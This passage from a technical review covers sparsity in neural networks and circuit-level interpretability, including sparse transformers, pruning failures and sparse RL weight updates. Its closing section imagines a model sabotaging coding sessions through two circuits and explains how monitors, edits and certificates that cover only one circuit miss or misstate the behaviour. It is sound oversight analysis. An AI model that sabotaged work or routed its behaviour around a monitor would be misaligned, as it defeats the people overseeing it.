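A more common choice is an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It can favour many small weights over one large one. With 100 inputs, a weight of 1 on one input and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.005 on every input has a total penalty of 0.5. If the attributions are proportional to the weights, the Gini coefficient correctly ranks the first case as sparser, at 0.99 compared with 0 for the second.

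Erion and colleagues tested the Gini prior on the records of about 13,000 patients. They trained each network on only 100 patients to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later from 35 items, such as age and laboratory results. Over 200 repetitions, networks with the Gini prior relied on fewer items and predicted more accurately than networks with L1 penalties. Sparsity probably helped because 100 patients are too few to learn reliable weights for all 35 items.

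An L1 penalty on the network's gradients did poorly on both counts, probably because gradients miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. A network can therefore lower a penalty based on a poor measure of importance without becoming sparse. This is a risk whenever researchers evaluate a network with the same measure they used to train it.

Attributions can also become concentrated when nobody is aiming for it. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied a method that makes classifiers robust by training them on inputs altered to mislead them. Suppose a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an adversary can change each input by up to ε. The most damaging change lowers the score for the right answer by

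ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

which is an L1 penalty inside the loss. An input is worth its weight only if its average association with the right answer exceeds ε, so training tends to shrink the weights on weaker inputs toward zero.

In linear classifiers, an ordinary L1 penalty concentrated the attributions almost as much as adversarial training did. In deep image classifiers of similar accuracy, adversarial training concentrated them considerably more than the penalty did. Concentrated attributions in a deep network therefore don't have to come from sparse weights. In a robust classifier, they may be a side effect of the training for robustness.

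### Weight-sparse transformers

Both of those studies measured how many inputs a network relies on. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to simplify the network's internal computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero.

After each training step, their procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The network starts dense and gradually becomes sparse, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads or writes. One table, which predicts the next token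 from the current one alone, stays dense so that the sparse weights do not have to store common pairs of tokens.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they learned a mask over very small units: single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They mean-ablated every unit outside the mask. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

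At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. An edge is a nonzero weight between two units in the circuit.

Some of this reduction may follow from the definition of an edge. If a circuit has 20 units that feed 20 others, a dense matrix connects them with 400 edges. A matrix with 1% of its weights nonzero would connect them with about four edges if the nonzero weights fell at random. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show that the task uses fewer units.

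### Closing a quotation mark with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine edges, so one can describe all of it:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
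3. At the end of the string, the head looks for a large key and finds the opening mark. It copies the value from there. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

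A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and another applies a threshold to that average. If this is right, the model should wrongly close a long nested list with only one bracket, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred.

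The full model, with nothing ablated, made this mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because the explanation predicted errors on a kind of input that the search had not used. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only the circuits' nodes, and the models did much worse on the tasks. But the circuits did not fully pass a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires, among other things, that replacing an irrelevant unit's activation with its value from any other input makes no difference. In early tests, the researchers found this requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

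These sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. For a given total number of weights, a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more data also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

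### Bridges to a dense model

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention block and each MLP. An encoder turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder turns them back. Besides predicting text, the combined system had to satisfy two further requirements:

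- the bridges must translate each model's activations accurately into the other's;
- if one model runs up to some layer and the other takes over from there, the output must still match the dense model's.

The bridges let the researchers alter one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's channel for quotation type to its value for a single mark. After translation, the change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

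These interventions show that a direction in the dense model represents the type of quotation mark and affects the model's answer. They don't show that the dense model finds the opening mark with one head or needs only nine connections for the task. It could spread the same steps over many heads and still respond to a change along that direction.

### Pruned circuits that misdescribe the sparse model

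Even the sparse model's small circuits come from a learned mask, and the search for that mask has all its usual freedom. A researcher who repeated the experiment in February 2026 with models trained on simple English stories found that this freedom caused problems.

The replication mostly confirmed the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the difference can't simply come from the sparse models having fewer weights between nodes. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

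But the circuits did not always describe the models they came from. The researcher searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. A circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes. That is somewhat reassuring, but the search could evidently build a small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

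Pruning also changed what some parts of the model did. In the full model, one head attended from the last token to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels were nearly inactive on every token except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to men's names in the full model responded to women's names after pruning.

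The clearest failure came on a variant of IOI in which the model had to continue sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. In every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. When both people have the same gender, this shortcut always gives the wrong pronoun. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, but many of the 77 circuits that passed the loss threshold gave it a probability near zero. All 77 searches used the same model and settings and differed only in their random starting point and data order.

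One cause may be normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the layers write, so the total shrinks and normalization magnifies what is left. A few nodes that contribute weakly to the right answer can then produce it with confidence. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This was only a partial solution, because the circuits then generalized better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

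The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which might have given more faithful circuits. All the problems are with the pruning method, so it is still unclear whether the sparse weights are easier to understand.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, without using masks, and recorded which next-token predictions changed. They then gave a language model the most affected passages and had it write short rules, as computer code, for when the weight matters.

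To score a rule, they first removed the weight at every token where the rule didn't apply, then separately removed it only where the rule did apply. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight at all other tokens caused no damage, while removing it only at those tokens caused as much damage as removing it everywhere. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect in both tests and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

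The researchers chose the best of 100 candidate rules for each weight, so some could have passed by luck. They therefore scored the chosen rules again on new text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
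| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The replication's two story models are the best comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse model seems less than twice as interpretable as the dense one on the original text, but it is about six times as interpretable after the repeated tests, because most of the dense model's apparent successes depended on the sample of text.

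This is good evidence that training for sparsity changes what individual weights do, and it doesn't rely on a pruned circuit. However, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and nearly all refer to the current token or its immediate neighbours. Single weights in the dense models usually had very small effects, so there was less for a rule to explain and more noise in the scores. Groups of dense weights might have clearer roles than single ones.

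### Pruning and retraining in turns

Training a sparse model from the beginning is expensive, so other researchers have tried to concentrate a behaviour in a model that already exists. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, alternates pruning with training:

1. Rank the remaining edges by attribution and cut the weakest, up to 30% at a time, using counterfactual ablation.
2. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, until the pruned model's outputs resemble the original's again.
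3. Keep the cut only if the model still does the task and still predicts other text about as well as before. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one ordinary attribution found in the unmodified model, by an average factor of 8.1. A separate test ran the same attribution search on the models before and after the procedure. For the behaviour targeted by the training, the search needed a median of 16 times fewer edges on IOI, 8 times fewer on copying a repeated sequence, 4 times fewer on subject-verb agreement and 2 times fewer on completing Python documentation. For the other behaviours, the median did not change.

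Several controls help identify the cause:

- With the weights fixed, the same pruning procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4.
- With training but no pruning, the participation ratio of the attributions ended at 0.99 of its starting value, so they became no more concentrated.
- With a random mask of the same size and up to 2,000 training steps, accuracy did not come close to the condensed circuit's in any of the 32 cases.

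The first two controls show that the reduction required both pruning and changes to the weights. The random mask is less informative for the smallest circuits, because sixteen edges drawn at random from thousands will almost never form a path from the input to the output, and training cannot make a circuit work without one. A stricter control would choose a connected path through unimportant heads and train the adapter on that path.

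Senthil Kumar also gives evidence that the condensed circuit resembles the original mechanism. The ordinary circuit in the unmodified model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size. Some overlap is inevitable because both methods rank edges in nearly the same way. Stronger evidence is that, in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible, the condensed circuit predicted which questions the original model would get wrong better than an ordinary circuit of the same size did.

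Other results show that training changed the computation. In GPT-2, the condensed IOI circuit had 24 heads, while an ordinary circuit of matched accuracy had 61. Earlier researchers had documented roles for 17 of the 24. Condensation dropped three of the eight known backup heads. Senthil Kumar also altered the signal that, according to the published account of IOI, determines which name later heads avoid. This changed the answer as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the original model. The condensed circuit therefore fits the published account better than the model the account describes does, perhaps because training removed other routes to the answer.

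The size of the final circuit also depends on the training procedure. When Senthil Kumar trained the mask and the adapter together, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 had 5 edges instead of 58, but joint training found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 cases. These edge counts exclude computation inside the adapter and the heads, so even a three-edge circuit, the smallest that condensation produced, could contain a complicated computation.

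### Sparse attention

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head a gate for each pair of tokens, which lets information through or blocks it. They then trained the model further to minimise the number of open gates, subject to a limit on its loss, without targeting any particular behaviour. The pressure to close gates increased when the loss was below the limit and eased when it was above.

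GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links between tokens, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A 64-token sequence has 2,080 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier one, so GPT-2 kept about five per head. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The researchers then patched heads and links one at a time, ranked each group by effect, and kept just enough from the top of each ranking to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of links had to fall steeply because training had closed over 99% of them. The number of heads, which fell from 61 to 9 on one copying task, is a better sign that the computation became simpler.

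The change also made influences between features easier to trace. When GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty attention heads carry 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse version.

Draye and colleagues show that a model can do without most of its attention after retraining, and they suggest that much of an ordinary model's attention is redundant. But the original GPT-2 used 61 heads for copying under the same test, and those heads could be doing useful work that the retrained model does in another way.

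### Pruned vision models

Removing weights after training doesn't necessarily make a network simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this with image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. As a control, Zhang gave the dense model the same further training without pruning. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang used a learned mask to find a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class.

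Counted in weights, the pruned models' circuits were about 3 and 9 times smaller. Counted in nodes, they were slightly larger:

| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all nodes in the circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of surviving weights in the circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Circuits in the pruned model have fewer weights only because the whole model does. Pruning removed 70% of the model's weights, but a circuit's share of the model's weights rose slightly, from 22.8% to 24.2% (second row). A circuit therefore has about 32% as many weights as before (0.3 × 24.2/22.8).

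Pruning also did not make the circuits for different classes more separate. It did make the weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but this did not simplify the network's decisions. On most measures of single neurons, SAE latents and maps of important pixels, further training without pruning (the control) changed the scores at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights did.

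To guard against the problems with learned masks, Zhang required circuits to match the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels, compared them only at equal fidelity, and limited the magnifying effect of normalization. Without this limit, the dense model's circuits lost much more fidelity than those of the most heavily pruned models, which could make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

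The circuits also contained weights the model needs. After pruning without further training, restoring the weights inside a class's original circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, compared with at most 42% when the same number of weights was restored from other circuits or random nodes.

Zhang explains the contrast with Gao and colleagues by suggesting that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in data, architecture and how far they reduced the weights. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would be a fairer test.

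### From a sparse twin to the dense model

A sparse model with the same ability as a dense one shows that a sparse solution exists, but not that the dense model uses it. Sparse solutions to the same task can also differ in size. GPT-2 can be retrained to do indirect object identification (IOI) with 58 edges or with 5, so neither number can be taken as the size of the mechanism it used before retraining.

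One alternative is to keep the original computation but rewrite it in sparse form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder latents at equal prediction loss. Factoring W exactly into two dense matrices did not give the same advantage. The sparsity is therefore a product of the method, because it depends on the constraint that the researchers put on A and B. But the units do approximate the original weights, with an error that researchers can measure directly.

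A sparse twin is most useful as a source of hypotheses about the dense model. Gao and colleagues' bracket counter suggested that dense models would make mistakes on long lists, and they did. But they might have failed for another reason, such as having seen few long lists in training. A stronger test would use a bridge to find the dense model's direction for bracket depth, check that the activation along it weakens as the list grows, and then restore that activation to its usual strength. If the dense model then closed the list correctly, it would share at least that step with its sparse twin.

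## Sparsity that ordinary training leaves behind

Most developers train a model to predict text or earn a reward, without adding any pressure toward sparsity. Training may still produce some. Trained MLPs had somewhat sparser connections between latents than random MLPs did, and fewer components recurred across examples as OLMo's pretraining went on. The meaning of such sparsity depends on its cause. A network might have few active units because each concept has a few units of its own, or because gradient descent tends to push weights and activations toward sparsity regardless of the data.

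### Gradient descent from a small start

The clearest theory of such a tendency concerns a model much simpler than a transformer. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear model that builds each coefficient from two weights, u and v:

prediction = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂ + …

This model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent moves through them differently. When there are more coefficients than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the starting size of the weights determines which one gradient descent reaches. It finds the solution with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) when the weights start very small, and the one with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the coefficients' squares)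 when they start large.

Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. If x and y are now the two coefficients, a perfect fit requires x + 2y = 2. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1), which uses only one input. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both. If every weight starts at the same value α and the steps are tiny, gradient descent ends up at the following points:

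| Starting value α | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow by multiplication. The second input is twice as large as the first, so by the time its u has grown a hundredfold, the first input's u has grown only tenfold. From a start of 0.01, the second input's u reaches about 1 and the first's about 0.1. Squaring these gives coefficients of about 1 and 0.01. From a large start, the weights barely grow, and the coefficients rise almost in proportion to the inputs, to 0.8 for the second and 0.4 for the first.

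This preference helps when only a few inputs matter. If r of the d inputs matter, the L1 solution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r log d, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

The theorem applies to a model much simpler than a transformer, with no attention and no hidden features. It concerns which inputs get a nonzero coefficient, not how a network represents concepts. The starting weights may also have to be extremely small, although deeper versions of the model can start with larger ones. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear networks, standard starting weights were right on the edge of the large-start regime. In a related model that multiplies two weight matrices, small starting weights favour a product of low rank, which acts along few directions but may have no zero entries. A similar bias in a transformer therefore needn't appear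 as a small number of active neurons.

### Few active neurons in ReLU transformers

Trained transformers with ReLU have few active neurons. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the MLP neurons with nonzero activations in Google's T5-Base language model. About half were active before training, since random weights produce positive and negative values equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, and 12% were active in the densest layer.

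The active neurons changed from token to token. Every neuron in the first layer was active at least occasionally, and about 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. Wider models had a smaller percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them, so whether they count as sparser depends on the measure.

The untrained network had half its neurons active, so a comparison with random weights would suggest that training caused the sparsity, but not that the network had learned anything meaningful. Li and colleagues trained image transformers on photographs with random labels, and then on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. In a third experiment, both the images and the labels were random and no example appeared twice, so there was nothing to learn or memorise. Activity in some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%,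 still far below half.

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for this sparsity. At the start of training, a neuron with activation p adds pv to the output, where v is a random vector with a mean of zero. Since v is unrelated to the right answer, the neuron on average increases the squared error by an amount proportional to p². Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by lowering p, whatever the data. The proof applies only at the start, because v soon comes to depend on the data. Li and colleagues describe training dynamics as a possible cause rather than an established one.

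The data did have some effect. With random images, the first layers were sparser than usual and the last ones denser. But a low number of active neurons isn't evidence that they represent concepts, because training on noise produces low numbers too, though the active neurons in a language model may still be meaningful. The right null model is therefore a network trained on random data rather than one with random weights.

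Most recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and these almost never output exactly zero. GELU, for example, turns −3 into about −0.004, so a count of nonzeros would include nearly every neuron. Li and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in their image models to make counting easier, which lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Studies of models with smooth functions have measured other kinds of sparsity. The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama, for instance, are those with the highest attribution on one task, and many other neurons may be active too.

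### Finding concepts with a few neurons

Sparse probing, which SAEBench applies to latents, can also show how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to seven Pythia models, which use GELU and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or a word is a verb, they trained classifiers, or probes, that could use only k neurons. They lowered k from 256 to 1 and measured how well the probes did on new data. If a probe still does well with one neuron, the model represents the feature sparsely.

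On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, but the trend varied a good deal between features. Larger models used fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security", and the smallest models represented some simple properties of the text most sparsely.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. A larger model has enough neurons to give one to a feature that a smaller model doesn't represent well. But it can also split one feature into several. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

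The probe itself has a sparsity prior, and a larger model gives it more neurons to choose from, with about 524,000 in the largest Pythia and 12,000 in the smallest. As with large SAE dictionaries, a larger pool makes chance matches more likely. This probably doesn't fully explain the trend, because a larger pool should have helped with parts of speech too.

A feature that is easy to read from one neuron may not depend on that neuron. Ablating a single neuron that responded to French raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The probing results are better evidence of concept-related sparsity from ordinary training than counts of active neurons are, but they show where one can find a concept, not how many neurons the model uses to process it.

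### What sparse data does to a network

Sparse data doesn't necessarily lead to sparse representations. In a toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions in which to store 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles to one another and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions (superposition), beginning with the less important ones.

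Sparsity in the data can also affect how a network learns. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. Each symbol had only a few likely expansions in the sparse languages and many in the dense ones. The transformers learned the sparse languages in a single step but the dense ones in two stages, first using the neighbouring token and only much later the rest of the context. Doubling the vocabulary made learning a sparse language take about 1.4 times as long. For a dense language, it doubled the time to the first stage and multiplied the time to the second by about eight. These results don't show that a network trained on a sparse language is itself sparse.

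### Weights that reinforcement learning seems to leave alone

Training can also be sparse in the sense that it changes only some of the weights. After pretraining, developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They then often use reinforcement learning (RL), which typically has the model produce its own answers and makes the better ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after RL. They found that RL had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models, whereas SFT had changed 85% to 94%.

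The changes were spread across many layers, and most of the matrices of changes had nearly full rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix whose only nonzero entries are the 100 on its diagonal is 99% zeros, but it acts on all 100 dimensions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models scored slightly better than those from ordinary training. More than 90% of their weights matched those of the ordinarily trained models to within 0.00001, and all matched to within 0.0001. This close match would mean less if few weights had moved by more than 0.0001 during ordinary training.

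They concluded that the main cause was training on text close to what the model would already produce. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged. An algorithm that usually changed few weights changed more than 90% of them when its training data was unlike the model's own output. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged when it was used and 68.8% when it was not.

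### Rounding small changes to zero

These models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, bf16 rounds away a change to a weight w if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, this is

0.02/256 ≈ 0.00008

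Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step. RL uses low learning rates, such as the 0.000001 in *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for training across distant computers. The change needed is about 80 times as large as such a step.

Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps can add up. Eighty steps in the same direction would change the bf16 value, but if the steps partly cancel, that value may be unchanged after thousands. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value. They used a somewhat higher learning rate of 0.000003, and calculated from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the changes in a step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that the 32-bit changes can be nearly dense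 even when about 99% of the bf16 values stay the same.

The most direct test is to train without bf16, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did in *RL's Razor*. With 32-bit weights, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. The test also bears on Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that RL preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended instead on how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task.

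The measured sparsity also depends on how researchers count unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between adjacent bf16 values grow with the size of the values. Near 0.02 the gaps are about 0.00012, so any change to a stored weight exceeds the tolerance. Near 0.001 they are about 0.000008, so a weight can move to the next value and still be counted as unchanged.

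Zhu and colleagues counted every change in a stored value. They found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, later measured two of the same models with the fixed tolerance:

| Model after RL | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, exact stored value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

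The choice of tolerance alone accounts for about 24 percentage points in each model.

Wu and colleagues also found exceptions to the contrast between RL and SFT. One model had 60% of its weights unchanged after SFT, and another had only 47% unchanged after RL. The learning rate may explain part of the usual contrast, since RL generally needs a lower one to stay stable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared.

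### The bias that rounding makes visible

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. The 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, so a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction will eventually change in bf16 as well. The pattern of stored changes therefore contains information about where training moves the weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same starting weights, but with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard index of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers RL away from the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly, and to rounding, which hides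 the small changes elsewhere.

Some of the overlap could come from rounding, because all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights need smaller changes to register. The chance level is based on changes falling at random among all weights, so it doesn't account for this. Zhu and colleagues also rotated some of the model's weights in a way that left its outputs the same, and the overlap disappeared. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure is responsible, but the rotation would also have changed which weights are small. Comparing weights of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

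In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) provide better evidence of a real tendency. They chose the important weights before any training, ranking them by Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a weight alters the probabilities of the model's own answers. For a single token, it is the variance of the weight's effect on the scores of the possible next tokens. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely and are the only likely continuations. A weight that raises both scores by 1 has a Fisher information of 0, because the probabilities stay the same, while a weight that raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a Fisher information of 1.

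When a model trains on its own answers, low Fisher information limits the average gradient:

|average gradient| ≤ (strength of the training signal) × √(Fisher information)

In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full training gave, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. Rounding can't explain why weights chosen in advance were so much more useful than random ones. These results are consistent with nearly all gradients being nonzero, since counting nonzero gradients doesn't measure how concentrated they are. But Zhang and colleagues caution that other small sets of weights might work too, much as different circuits can do the same task.

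The training algorithm also has a large effect. Adam adjusts the step for each weight so that weights with small gradients still move a fair amount, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each step proportional to the gradient. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that SGD changed only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights in RL, compared with about 8% to 13% for a standard version of Adam, and the models did about equally well on most tests. Neither percentage can be the share of weights the task requires. Bf16 probably contributes to the difference by hiding the very small steps SGD takes for most weights.

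Two runs that change many of the same weights may still learn different things. Wu and colleagues found that the changes from separate RL runs on the same base model were nearly at right angles. For example, if one run changes two weights by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), both change the same weights, but the changes are at right angles. Finding the same set of changed weights across runs is therefore weak evidence that part of the network is devoted to reasoning, or to any other concept.

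The sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues first reported was thus partly a real tendency of training and partly a product of how the models store numbers and how the researchers compared them. The two parts can vary separately. Suppose ten weights all have a bf16 value of 0.02, and training moves one by 0.0005 and the other nine by 0.00004. Only one weight changes in bf16, but the participation ratio of the 32-bit changes is 2.8, so they are less concentrated than if only one weight had moved. If all ten weights move by 0.00004, none changes in bf16, even though the participation ratio is 10 and the changes are spread evenly.

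## Relying on a sparse finding to oversee a model

People who oversee a model could use a sparse finding in several ways. A company might watch a few features while the model works and alert a person when they become active. A developer might change a few units to remove an unwanted behaviour. An auditor might examine them and certify that the model lacks some dangerous tendency. These uses depend on different properties:

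| Use | What has to be true | What happens if other units also matter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The units are active when the behaviour occurs and rarely otherwise | The monitor misses some cases |
| Editing | The model needs the units for this behaviour and for little else | Some or all of the behaviour survives |
| Certifying absence | Nothing outside the units can produce the behaviour | The certificate is false |

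Monitoring has the weakest requirement because it needs only a reliable correlate. A latent that is active whenever a model deceives a user would be useful even if the model did not use it. Editing requires necessity, meaning that the behaviour stops when the units are removed, and specificity, which many circuits made of whole components lack. Certification requires completeness on every input the model might receive. High faithfulness alone establishes none of these, since it shows only that the units are sufficient on the inputs tested.

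### Two circuits, and an average of 95%

Suppose a model sabotages 200 out of a million coding sessions, 100 through circuit A and 100 through a separate circuit B, and investigators have found only A. A perfect monitor on A catches half the cases, which is still useful. If the circuit is chosen at random each time, the monitor has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of catching at least one of five acts of sabotage. But if A handles Python and B handles every other language, the monitor doesn't protect someone who never uses Python.

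A developer who removes A prevents at most 100 cases, and perhaps none if B takes over when A is missing, as backup heads do. An auditor who sees A stay inactive throughout a test and certifies that the model doesn't sabotage code is wrong about the model as a whole. This is the most harmful of the three mistakes because people may drop other safeguards once they have the certificate, while someone whose monitor misses cases still has a reason to keep looking.

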